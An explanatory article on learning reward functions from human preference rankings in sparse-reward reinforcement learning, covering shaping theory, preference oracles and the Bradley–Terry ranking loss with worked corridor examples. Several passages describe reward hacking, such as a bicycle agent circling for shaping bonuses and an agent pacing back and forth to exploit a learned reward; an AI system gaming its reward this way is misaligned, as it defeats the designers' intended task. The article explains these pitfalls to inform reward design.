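# Learning Reward Functions from Human Preference Rankings in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning

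## Why does reinforcement learning struggle when reward is sparse?

Learning a reward function from preference rankings is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. A judge ranks examples of the program's behaviour. A learning algorithm then fits a numerical reward that reproduces the ranking, and the program trains on that reward. The judge can be a person, a piece of software, an AI model or an existing reward signal. Researchers have applied the technique widely in simulated control, robotics and games. It is appealing partly because it may help with tasks whose natural reward is *sparse*, meaning zero almost everywhere and typically positive only on success.

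### The basic vocabulary

Researchers call the program that acts the *agent* and everything it acts upon the *environment*. For example, the environment might be a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7. The agent starts in cell 3. A key lies in cell 1, a locked door stands between cells 5 and 6, and the goal is cell 7. The agent picks up the key by entering cell 1, and the door opens only if the agent has the key. One attempt, called an *episode*, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 20 steps. The corridor is a one-dimensional version of Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a standard test environment in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square.

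The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here, it consists of the agent's cell, whether the agent has the key, and how much time is left. The *actions* are a step left and a step right, and a step into a wall or a locked door leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* is the rule, possibly a random one, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

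The *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. In the corridor it is 1 for the step into cell 7 and 0 for everything else. The *return* of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

R(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The shortest success takes eight steps, two to the left and six to the right. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A success on the twelfth step returns about 0.31, and a trajectory that never reaches the goal returns 0. The agent must find an *optimal policy*, one with the highest expected return.

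### Reaching a success at all

Before the first reward, every action looks equally good, so a standard algorithm moves more or less at random. The shortest route to success requires eight particular moves in a row, and the chance of making them all by coin flip is (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. If every distance were doubled, the chance would be 1 in 65,536.

That understates the random agent's chances, because it has 20 steps and can recover from its mistakes. It reaches the goal in about 12% of episodes. But the extra steps stop helping as the corridor grows, because the distance a random walk covers grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If every distance and the time limit are ten times longer, the chance of success falls below one in a million, a difficulty known as the problem of *exploration*.

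Random exploration takes much longer in some environments. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyses a chain of N states in which one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. A random agent reaches the end with probability 2^−(N−1), so the expected number of episodes grows exponentially with the length of the chain. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a diver sinks one row per step through an N-by-N grid, drifting left or right, with a chest in the bottom right-hand corner. At N = 50, a random diver needs about 2⁵⁰ episodes to reach the chest, or roughly a quadrillion (misprinted in the paper as "quintillion"). A diver that goes right wherever it already knows how, and experiments only in unfamiliar cells, reaches it within 50 episodes. The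 task itself is easy, and the random diver needs so many more episodes because it explores without direction.

With A actions and T steps there are A^T possible action sequences, and if only one earns a reward, any algorithm may have to try almost all of them. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) proved this worst case and then checked how often practical problems resemble it. They mapped every state of 155 deterministic environments, drawn from Atari games and two other benchmarks. For each action they computed the expected return of taking it and then behaving at random. In 104 environments, picking the action with the highest such return was optimal. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

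Random exploration therefore works better than the worst case suggests if random play succeeds more often after a good move than after a bad one. This is true in the corridor, where an agent moving at random is more likely to succeed once it is nearer the key. The difference remains in a long corridor, but successes are too rare for the agent to measure it.

### Finding out which steps mattered

Suppose the agent wanders for 20 steps and happens to enter cell 7 on the last one. It has taken 20 actions and received a single reward of 1. Fetching the key was essential and bumping into the door was useless, but the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Working out how much each action influenced the outcome is the problem of *credit assignment*. *SpikeCredit* (2026) explains that this is difficult because many step-by-step explanations fit the same final result, and still counts sparse reward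 among the field's fundamental challenges.

Most algorithms assign credit according to how close an action is in time to the reward. In the simplest form of *temporal-difference learning*, the agent estimates the future return for each state and action, and corrects each estimate using the one that follows it. The first success in the corridor raises only the estimate for the step from cell 6 to cell 7. The next success raises the estimate for the step before that. Even if the agent takes the shortest route every time, the first move towards the key gets credit only after eight successes. Real systems can speed this up, but they are still biased towards recent actions, and the decisive action in this task comes early.

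In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) use a key-and-door task to distinguish exploration problems from credit assignment problems. The agent must first find successful trajectories through exploration. If it has stored enough of them and still does not improve, the problem is credit assignment. They cite several standard algorithms, including PPO, that often fail to learn from a few isolated successes, and report large gains from replaying those successes more often. They consider it an open question how many successes are enough.

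Longer tasks make this worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, observes that a single reward at the end of a task becomes sparser and noisier per step as the task gets longer.

### Sparse, delayed and dense rewards

A *dense* reward gives informative feedback at most steps. In the corridor, let d be the number of steps left on the shortest route to the goal, via the key if the agent does not have it yet. At the start, d is 8. A dense reward might add 0.1 for each step that lowers d and subtract 0.1 for each step that raises it.

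A *delayed* reward gives the same amounts in lumps, say every ten steps. The agent no longer sees which step earned what, but the totals still distinguish one failure from another. Suppose one agent fetches the key but runs out of time in cell 4, while another never finds the key and ends up in cell 5. Their progress rewards total +0.5 and −0.2 respectively, whether they arrive step by step or in lumps, but under the success-only reward both agents get 0. Delayed reward is therefore the easier problem, and a method that copes with it may still fail with success-only reward. Pignatelli and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses the two, and they separate them by how actions influence the outcome. With delay, actions may change the outcome often but late, while with sparsity the outcome hardly varies whatever the agent does.

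Rewards can be effectively sparse even when the agent receives one at every step. In Mountain Car, a classic control problem, the agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the top of a hill, and the usual version stops after 200 steps. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* reports that random attempts all score −200, so an untrained agent learns nothing from these rewards.

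### Why people write sparse rewards, and how dense ones misfire

A sparse reward is easy to specify because the designer needs only a test for success, not a theory of how to achieve it. Goal-based sparse rewards are not immune to *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward by means the designer did not intend, but *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) notes that they suffer less from it.

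Sources disagree about how common sparse rewards are. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that practitioners tend to avoid them because current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) write in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* that modern work frequently uses 0-or-1 outcome rewards, both for language-model reasoning and for robots. The disagreement probably reflects whether training starts from a pretrained model. Such a model often succeeds on some attempts from the outset, which solves much of the exploration problem but not credit assignment. To address the latter, Tsao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the steps of successful episodes from those of failed ones, and rewarded the robot for steps that resembled the successful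 ones. This made fine-tuning a pretrained robot model converge about twice as fast as with the outcome reward alone.

The older remedy is *reward shaping*, in which someone who knows the task adds bonuses for progress by hand. The standard example of how this can go wrong is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments the agent earned a bonus whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

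Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back therefore give a net reward of +1. With no discount and no time limit, the agent can repeat this forever, whereas it receives the goal reward only once. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem for a football robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, since touching the ball repeatedly can earn more reward than scoring.

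### Shaping that leaves the task alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*. For every step from a state s to a state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, … and ends in s_T, the discounted bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

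The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term except the last, so the sum telescopes to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. The return of every trajectory from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and an optimal policy stays optimal.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for tasks without a time limit, potential-based shaping preserves the whole ordering of trajectory distributions if and only if those trajectory distributions have the same distribution of starting states. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can make a worse policy look best.

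The progress reward in the corridor has this form, with γ = 1 and Φ = −d/10. A step forward and a step back cancel, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth, and every success earns the same bonus of 0.8 however much the agent wandered. When an episode runs out of time, the theorem requires the potential to return to zero, which adds a final reward of 0.3 for the agent in cell 4 and 1.0 for the agent in cell 5. Both failures then total 0.8 and tie again. Potential-based shaping therefore gives feedback earlier without changing the ranking of complete trajectories, including ties. Without the final reward, the failures rank by progress, which may well help a learner, but the theorem no longer applies.

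The harder problem is choosing Φ. The ideal potential of a state is the best return achievable from it, because the agent could then tell immediately from each step's reward whether the step was a mistake. But as Memarian and colleagues object, anyone who knew those values would already have solved the task. A designer who has a map can use rough estimates instead. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent must collect numbered flags in order on a grid, and the potential is based on how many it has collected so far. On harder problems the gains can be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based version only marginally improved learning speed, though its terms tolerated changes of scale much better.

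### Learning the reward instead

A person who cannot write down Φ for a robot arm can often still tell which of two attempts went better. The methods in the rest of this account start from that ability, and most of them follow the same loop:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores its trajectories.
2. A judge ranks some of them, often two at a time. In the corridor, a judge might place the failure that found the key above the one that did not.
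3. A learning algorithm adjusts a *reward model*, usually a neural network that outputs a reward for each state and action, until the trajectories the judge preferred have the higher totals.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's output, and the loop starts again with its new behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues ran this loop with human judges in 2017. Memarian and colleagues replaced the judges with the sparse reward itself, which can at least rank successes above failures. Repeating the loop matters because a reward model fitted to clumsy early attempts may be badly wrong about later, more skilful ones. The loop does not force the fitted reward into the potential-based form, so the 1999 guarantee does not carry over. Whether the agent learns the intended task depends on how closely the reward model's ranking of trajectories matches the judge's.

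## What is a preference oracle, and when do two rewards agree with it?

A *preference oracle* is an idealised judge who can compare any two trajectories. Memarian and colleagues define it as a relation ≤ that orders all of an environment's trajectories, where τ₁ ≤ τ₂ means that τ₂ is at least as good as τ₁. The oracle doesn't give scores or reasons. A reward function agrees with the oracle if trajectories the oracle ranks higher always have higher returns and tied trajectories have equal returns.

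Any reward function r is also an oracle in its own right. Compute the return R_r of every trajectory, and let

τ₁ ≤_r τ₂ exactly when R_r(τ₁) ≤ R_r(τ₂).

In the corridor, the success-only reward with γ = 0.9 puts the eight-step success at the top, slower successes below it, and all the failures tied at the bottom. Memarian and colleagues call such a ranking a *total order*, but a total order has no ties between different items, so the exact term is *total preorder*.

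Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete oracle. Even the corridor allows almost a million trajectories from its starting cell, which makes over 400 billion pairs. A judge could sort the trajectories with about 20 million comparisons, but only if the judge is consistent, so that many answers follow from earlier ones.

### Judges who go in circles

The definition assumes that the judge's preferences are *complete* and *transitive*. Completeness means the judge can compare any two trajectories, even if only to declare a tie. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Returns are numbers, so every ranking that comes from a reward function has both properties, but a person's preferences may have neither.

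Completeness fails when two trajectories are incomparable. Suppose one robot cleans a room quickly but scratches the floor, and another is slow but careful. A judge may be unable to say which did better. This is not necessarily a tie. If it were, making the fast robot a second faster should lead the judge to prefer it, but the judge may still be unable to choose. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a goal as a reward function rules out incomparability, and that anyone who does so should ask whether that is appropriate.

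Transitivity can fail even if the judge follows a simple rule. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of a judge who looks at a robot's position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three. Suppose three attempts have these scores:

| Attempt | Position | Speed | Stability |
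|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on position and speed, B beats C on position and stability, and C beats A on speed and stability. A matching reward function would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A), which is impossible. Three people who each judge by a different column and decide by majority vote would produce the same cycle, even though each person's own preferences are consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it can arise whenever a dataset pools the preferences of several judges.

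Many methods allow for inconsistent answers by treating them as random. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is a logistic function of the difference between their returns. This allows for occasional mistakes but not a stable cycle of preferences, because the model still imposes a total ordering, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

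The model requires more than transitivity. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each figure implies a difference in return of 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2, and the judge should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the actual figure is 60%, no reward function fits all three exactly, even though the judge's majority choices are consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that the differences implied by the judge's preference rates must sum to zero around every cycle.

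One response is to do without a reward function. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy beats it on average in pairwise comparisons. In the cycle above, if all three preferences are equally strong, the optimal policy chooses A, B and C with equal probability. They proved that such a policy exists under a standard technical condition on the environment, and that an algorithm can find an exact solution in polynomial time, as with ordinary rewards. The rest of this report covers methods that fit a reward, which can at best approximate a judge whose preferences form a cycle.

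### Consistent rankings that no reward reproduces

Even a complete and transitive ranking may not correspond to any reward function of the usual kind, which depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot laying a table takes a fork or a knife from one tray, then a fork or a knife from a second. The judge wants one of each, in either order. Let f₁ and k₁ be the rewards for taking a fork or a knife from the first tray, and f₂ and k₂ the corresponding rewards for the second.

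- Fork-then-knife must beat fork-then-fork, so f₁ + γk₂ > f₁ + γf₂, and therefore k₂ > f₂.
- Knife-then-fork must beat knife-then-knife, so k₁ + γf₂ > k₁ + γk₂, and therefore f₂ > k₂.

These requirements contradict each other. The judge is consistent, but the value of a fork depends on what the robot took earlier, and the reward function's input doesn't include that. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) proves that such cases exist for rankings of trajectories and for rankings of policies, and shows how to detect them in a small environment. Each return is a weighted sum of unknown rewards, so each comparison is a linear inequality, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none exist.

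The table-laying problem goes away if the state includes what the robot is holding. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for policies, showing that ordinary rewards cannot express a preference for "one of each" but *reward machines*, which give the reward function a small memory, can. If a reward model cannot fit a judge's rankings, an engineer should therefore check what information the model receives before blaming the judge.

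### Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies

Memarian and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ *total order equivalent*, written r ≡ r′, if they rank every pair of trajectories the same way:

τ₁ ≤_r τ₂ exactly when τ₁ ≤_r′ τ₂, for all τ₁ and τ₂.

The returns themselves may differ. For example, multiplying every reward by 5 changes the returns but none of the comparisons.

Their main theorem concerns environments with *deterministic dynamics*, in which a state and an action together fix the next state. In such an environment, equivalent reward functions have exactly the same optimal policies. The proof is easiest to follow when every episode eventually ends:

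1. Take any state s and action a. Because nothing is left to chance, the agent can produce any trajectory that is possible from s simply by choosing the right actions. The best return it can get after taking a is therefore the return of the best single trajectory that starts that way: Q*_r(s, a) = max R_r(τ), where τ ranges over the trajectories that begin in s with a and run to the end of the episode.
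2. The action a is optimal in s if Q*_r(s, a) is at least as large as Q*_r(s, b) for every other action b. By step 1, this means that some trajectory beginning with a ranks at least as high as every other trajectory from s.
3. That condition refers only to the ranking, not to the size of any return. Since r′ produces the same ranking, the same trajectory meets the condition under r′.
4. The two reward functions therefore have the same optimal actions in every state. An optimal policy is one that takes only optimal actions, so they have the same optimal policies too.

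The proof uses comparisons of trajectories from every state, including states in the middle of an episode. A judge who ranks only complete episodes from the starting cell provides less information, but still enough to identify the best behaviour from that cell.

### Rewards can share an optimal policy and disagree about failures

The converse of the theorem is false. In the corridor with γ = 1, the success-only reward gives every success a return of 1 and every failure 0. If we add the earlier progress reward, 0.1 for each step towards the goal and −0.1 for each step away, every success from the starting cell returns 1.8 and no failure returns more than 0.7. The optimal policies from that cell are therefore still the ones that always reach the goal in time. But a failed episode in which the agent fetched the key and ended in cell 4 now ranks above one in which it ended in cell 5 without the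 key, and an equivalent reward would have to leave them tied.

Suppose instead that the designer gets the sign wrong, subtracting 0.05 for every step towards the goal and adding 0.05 for every step away from it. A success still returns 0.6 and the best failure returns only 0.1, so the optimal policies from the start are again the same. But the reward now ranks the failures in reverse order, so an agent that has never succeeded will learn to stay away from the key.

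For this reason, agreement about the best behaviour is a weak test of a reward function. Abel and colleagues give the example of a small grid with a goal and a fire. If the task is defined only as reaching the goal as quickly as possible, it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that waits at the start. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that the learner usually does not find an optimal policy in complex environments, so a reward function should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

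### Where chance breaks the theorem

A chess player can accept a draw or play on, with an equal chance of winning or losing. Consider two reward functions for this decision:

| | Loss | Draw | Win | Expected return of playing on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw worth little | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 | Play on |
| Draw worth a lot | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 | Accept the draw |

Both reward functions rank a loss below a draw and a draw below a win, but the optimal actions under them are opposite. Step 1 of the proof no longer holds, because the player cannot choose to win. The value of playing on is an average over two outcomes, so it depends on the gaps between the returns as well as their order.

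Memarian and colleagues' definition, read literally, excludes this counterexample. They describe the oracle as ranking trajectories sampled from the environment, but their formal definition covers every finite sequence of states and actions, including ones that cannot occur, such as two draws in a row. With γ = 0.9, two draws return 1.9 if a draw is worth 1, and 17.1 if it is worth 9. A single win returns 10, so the two reward functions rank two draws and a win in opposite orders and are not equivalent.

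Skalse and Abate proved a general result of this kind for infinite trajectories. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories the same way and γ is at least 0.5, then one function's return is always a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Two such reward functions also rank all gambles over trajectories the same way, so randomness would not make them disagree.

But Skalse and Abate note that this result can fail if the ranking covers only trajectories that can actually occur, for example in a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state. The chess decision has this shape. They consider the full set, which includes impossible trajectories, more relevant because a reward function should keep its meaning when the environment changes. For learning from rankings, however, the restricted set seems more realistic, since the trajectories usually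 come from an agent acting in a real or simulated environment.

### Ranking gambles instead of outcomes

When outcomes depend on chance, the judge has to rank probability distributions over trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues define a reward function as ranking these distributions by expected return, and illustrate this with a self-driving car. Driving safely returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, although most people would presumably prefer to leave the car parked.

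Rankings of single trajectories could not have revealed the problem, because the person and the reward function both rank driving safely first, staying parked second and crashing last. If a crash returned −100, that order would stay the same, but the risky policy's expected return would be −1, which is worse than staying parked. A designer can discover the problem only by asking the person to compare the risky policy with staying parked.

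A judge who sees only one sample from each policy can prefer the worse policy. Suppose a win is worth 10, a draw 1 and a loss 0, and that playing on instead of taking a draw wins 20% of the time and otherwise loses. Playing on has an expected return of 2, so it is better than taking the draw. But a judge who compares one finished game with a draw will prefer the draw 80% of the time. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) constructs a similar case, in which comparisons of sampled trajectories favour the policy with the lower expected return. To avoid this, the judge has to see how often each outcome happens, or say how much better one outcome is than another.

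The same difficulty affects language models, where chance determines which prompt a user will type. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always pick the best model if it learns only from comparisons like "this answer is better than that one". One model may be better on some prompts and worse on others, and the comparisons do not show how much each difference matters.

According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, which draws on *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), an ordinary reward function can capture a judge's preferences between gambles only if they satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, plus a fifth. The four include completeness, transitivity and *independence*, which requires that a judge who prefers A to B still prefer A when both options carry the same added chance of some third outcome. People often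 violate independence, most famously in the Allais paradox.

Caution is also hard to express. A judge might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the return. Skalse and Abate showed that no step-by-step reward can generally reproduce the standard curves, again over all conceivable trajectories. One reason is that whether a cautious agent accepts a gamble may depend on how much reward it has already received, which the current state may not record.

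### What rankings leave undetermined

Even unlimited answers from a perfect judge would not determine a single reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for different kinds of comparison, assuming unlimited data. They considered complete trajectories, which they define as running forever from a permitted starting state, and *segments*, which are finite clips that can start anywhere.

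| What the judge compares | Changes to the reward that the answers cannot reveal | Always enough to act optimally under chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trajectories, without error | Rescaling; potential-based shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards on unreachable steps; sometimes more | No |
| Segments, without error | Rescaling and rewards on impossible steps; in some environments, also changes to the relative sizes of rewards | No |
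| Distributions over complete trajectories, without error | Rescaling; the same kind of shaping; rewards on unreachable steps | Yes |
| Complete trajectories, with Bradley–Terry errors | The same kind of shaping; rewards on unreachable steps | Yes |
| Segments, with Bradley–Terry errors | Rewards on impossible steps | Yes |

A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't. A perfect judge always prefers a draw to a loss, whether the draw is worth 1 or 9. A judge who errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts prefers the draw 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 99.99% of the time if it is worth 9, so the error rate reveals how much better the draw is. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing each pair many times. The result in the last row of the table also depends on unusual questions, because their proof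 recovers the reward for a single step by comparing it with an empty segment, so it would be unwise to rely on human error for this information in practice.

The shaping entries require equal potential at every start because shaping shifts a trajectory's return by an amount that depends on its starting state. Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 result on shaping requires matching starting states for the same reason. If some corridor episodes start in cell 5 without the key, they begin ten steps from the goal instead of eight. With γ = 1 and the earlier potential of minus one tenth of the remaining distance, a success from cell 3 returns 1.8 and a success from cell 5 returns 2.0, although the two were tied before shaping. A judge who compares attempts from different starts can therefore detect some shaping that a judge who always sees the same start cannot.

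Comparing segments reveals even more about the reward, because their returns shift by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which also depends on where the segment ends after n steps. This helps recover the judge's own reward function, but leaves less freedom to choose one that is easier to learn from. Comparing complete trajectories from a single start preserves that freedom.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the changes listed in the first row of the table are undetectable, and that other undetectable changes exist in at least some environments, but the full set is still unknown. More recent work applies the same approach to new kinds of feedback. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) identifies all the reward functions that would produce the same answers, then examines what can be guaranteed despite the ambiguity.

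The freedom to assign any reward to unreachable steps is harmless only while the environment stays the same. In the corridor, no trajectory crosses from cell 5 to cell 6 without the key, so rankings of possible trajectories give no information about the reward for doing so. A reward model will still assign that step a number. If an engineer later reuses the model in a corridor where the door is open, that number may determine whether the agent walks straight to the goal or turns back for a key it doesn't need.

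## How does a pairwise ranking loss produce a reward function?

A judge's answers give an order but no numbers. A learning algorithm gets numbers from them by gradually adjusting the reward model to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly the model reproduces the answers. The usual choice is a *pairwise ranking loss*, which takes two trajectories at a time and penalises the model for scoring the less preferred one too high relative to the other.

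### From returns to a loss

The loss starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R(A) and R(B) be the sums of the reward model's outputs along trajectories A and B, usually without discounting. The probability that the judge prefers A is then

P = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The second form, which follows from dividing the top and bottom by exp R(A), is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Let y be the judge's label, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for a tie. The *cross-entropy loss* for the pair is

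L = −y ln P − (1 − y) ln(1 − P).

Suppose the reward model gives A a return of 2 and B a return of 1. Then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. If the judge prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the judge prefers B, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.313. The algorithm looks for rewards that make the total loss over all the labelled pairs small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, not because it captures everything that makes preferences vary.

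### Which way each reward moves

To reduce the loss, the algorithm needs to know how the loss changes with each reward. Differentiating gives a short answer:

∂L/∂R(A) = P − y and ∂L/∂R(B) = y − P.

A return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so the loss has the same derivative with respect to each step's reward as with respect to the whole return. *Gradient descent* moves each reward in the direction opposite its derivative, by the size of the derivative times a small constant called the *learning rate*. In the example, P − y is −0.269, so the update raises the reward of every step in A by 0.269 times the learning rate and lowers the reward of every step in B by the same amount, whether the step came early or late.

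| R(A) − R(B), when the judge prefers A | P | Loss | Push on every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The push equals the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong or barely gets right. If judges see the same pair many times and choose A 73% of the time, the pushes in the two directions balance when the difference in return is about 1. If they always choose A, the difference keeps growing without limit, which is one reason practical systems penalise large network weights.

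A neural network computes the reward for every state from the same weights, so an update that changes the reward for one state also changes it for states the network represents similarly. This allows a few hundred labels to cover millions of states, but an accidental association can spread just as widely.

### Tied pairs

With a label of 0.5, the derivative for A is P − 0.5. If A's return is 2 and B's is 1, the derivative is +0.231, so the update lowers A's rewards and raises B's. Further updates do the same until the two returns are equal, where the loss reaches its minimum of ln 2, or about 0.693.

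Ibarz, Leike and colleagues labelled ties this way in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two Atari games with very sparse rewards, a high proportion of the clip pairs were ties because neither clip contained a reward. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards make preference learning harder because fewer labels are informative.

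Other methods leave ties out. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026), which trains a reward model on camera images of robot tasks, excludes tied pairs to avoid forcing equal scores on states with no strict preference between them. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows judges to declare a tie, but its printed loss has no term for ties.

How the algorithm handles ties probably matters more when reward is sparse, because a judge who looks only at success ranks all failures equally. If the algorithm trains on those ties, it pushes the reward model to give the same score to a failed agent that found the key and one that did not. If it drops them, the model can rank failures by how much they have in common with successes. Training on ties reproduces the judge's ranking more faithfully, but dropping them may produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

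### From whole trajectories to single steps

The judge labels whole trajectories, and the update raises the reward of every step in the preferred trajectory equally and lowers the reward of every step in the other equally. The learned rewards still differ from step to step because the same step can occur in many trajectories. If a step occurs equally often in both members of a pair, the increase and decrease cancel, so the update changes only the rewards of steps that occur more often in one trajectory than in the other.

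Take three attempts at the corridor, in which the agent starts in cell 3, the key is in cell 1 and the goal is cell 7:

- **A** fetches the key and walks to the goal in eight steps.
- **B** fetches the key, pushes against the end wall 15 times, walks back as far as cell 4 and runs out of time.
- **C** walks to cell 5 without the key and pushes against the locked door 18 times.

The judge ranks A above B and B above C. Suppose the reward model doesn't take the clock as an input and has one adjustable number for each combination of cell, key and direction. If these numbers all start at zero, every return is 0 and every P is 0.5, so each pair contributes to the update of a step's number with a weight of 0.5 for each time that step occurs.

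| Step | A over B | A over C | B over C | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five steps to the key and back to cell 4 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Each of the three steps from cell 4 to the goal, with the key | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Pushing against the end wall | −7.5 | 0 | +7.5 | 0 |
| Each of the two steps from cell 3 to cell 5, without the key | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Pushing against the locked door | 0 | −9 | −9 | −18 |

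Comparing B with C gives credit to the useless action of pushing against the wall, because B contains a lot of it. Comparing A with B takes that credit away. Neither pair identifies the useful steps by itself, but A, B and C together do.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the returns after this update are 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B and −32.6 for C. The reward model now ranks the pairs that include C correctly by such a wide margin that they have almost no weight in the next update. That update comes almost entirely from the pair of A and B. It lowers the reward for pushing against the wall to −0.64 and raises the reward for the last three steps to 0.14 each. The steps that fetch the key keep their reward of 0.1 each. An agent training on this reward model gets feedback on its first step towards the key, whereas temporal-difference learning on the success-only reward needed eight successes for credit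 to reach that step.

The loss doesn't require the reward to be spread so evenly. A reward model that gave 2 for entering the goal, 1 for picking up the key and 0 for every other step would also rank the three attempts correctly. The reward is spread out because gradient descent started from zero and changed the rewards of all the differing steps at once.

The reward model can also be wrong about trajectories it hasn't seen. No attempt included a step from cell 2 back to cell 3 without the key, so that step still has a reward of 0. An agent that walks back and forth between cells 3 and 2 for the whole episode therefore collects 10 × 0.1 = 1.0, slightly more than the 0.93 that the model now gives to the shortest success. One more comparison, in which the judge ranks this trajectory below A, is enough to correct the order, but the judge can make that comparison only after the agent has tried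 the trajectory.

### Human judges in the loop

Learning from preferences is older than deep reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Some earlier systems asked people to compare whole trajectories, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues estimate takes about ten times as much human time per comparison as short clips.

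Their system runs the steps of the loop at the same time and shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says the clips can't be compared, in which case the system discards the pair.

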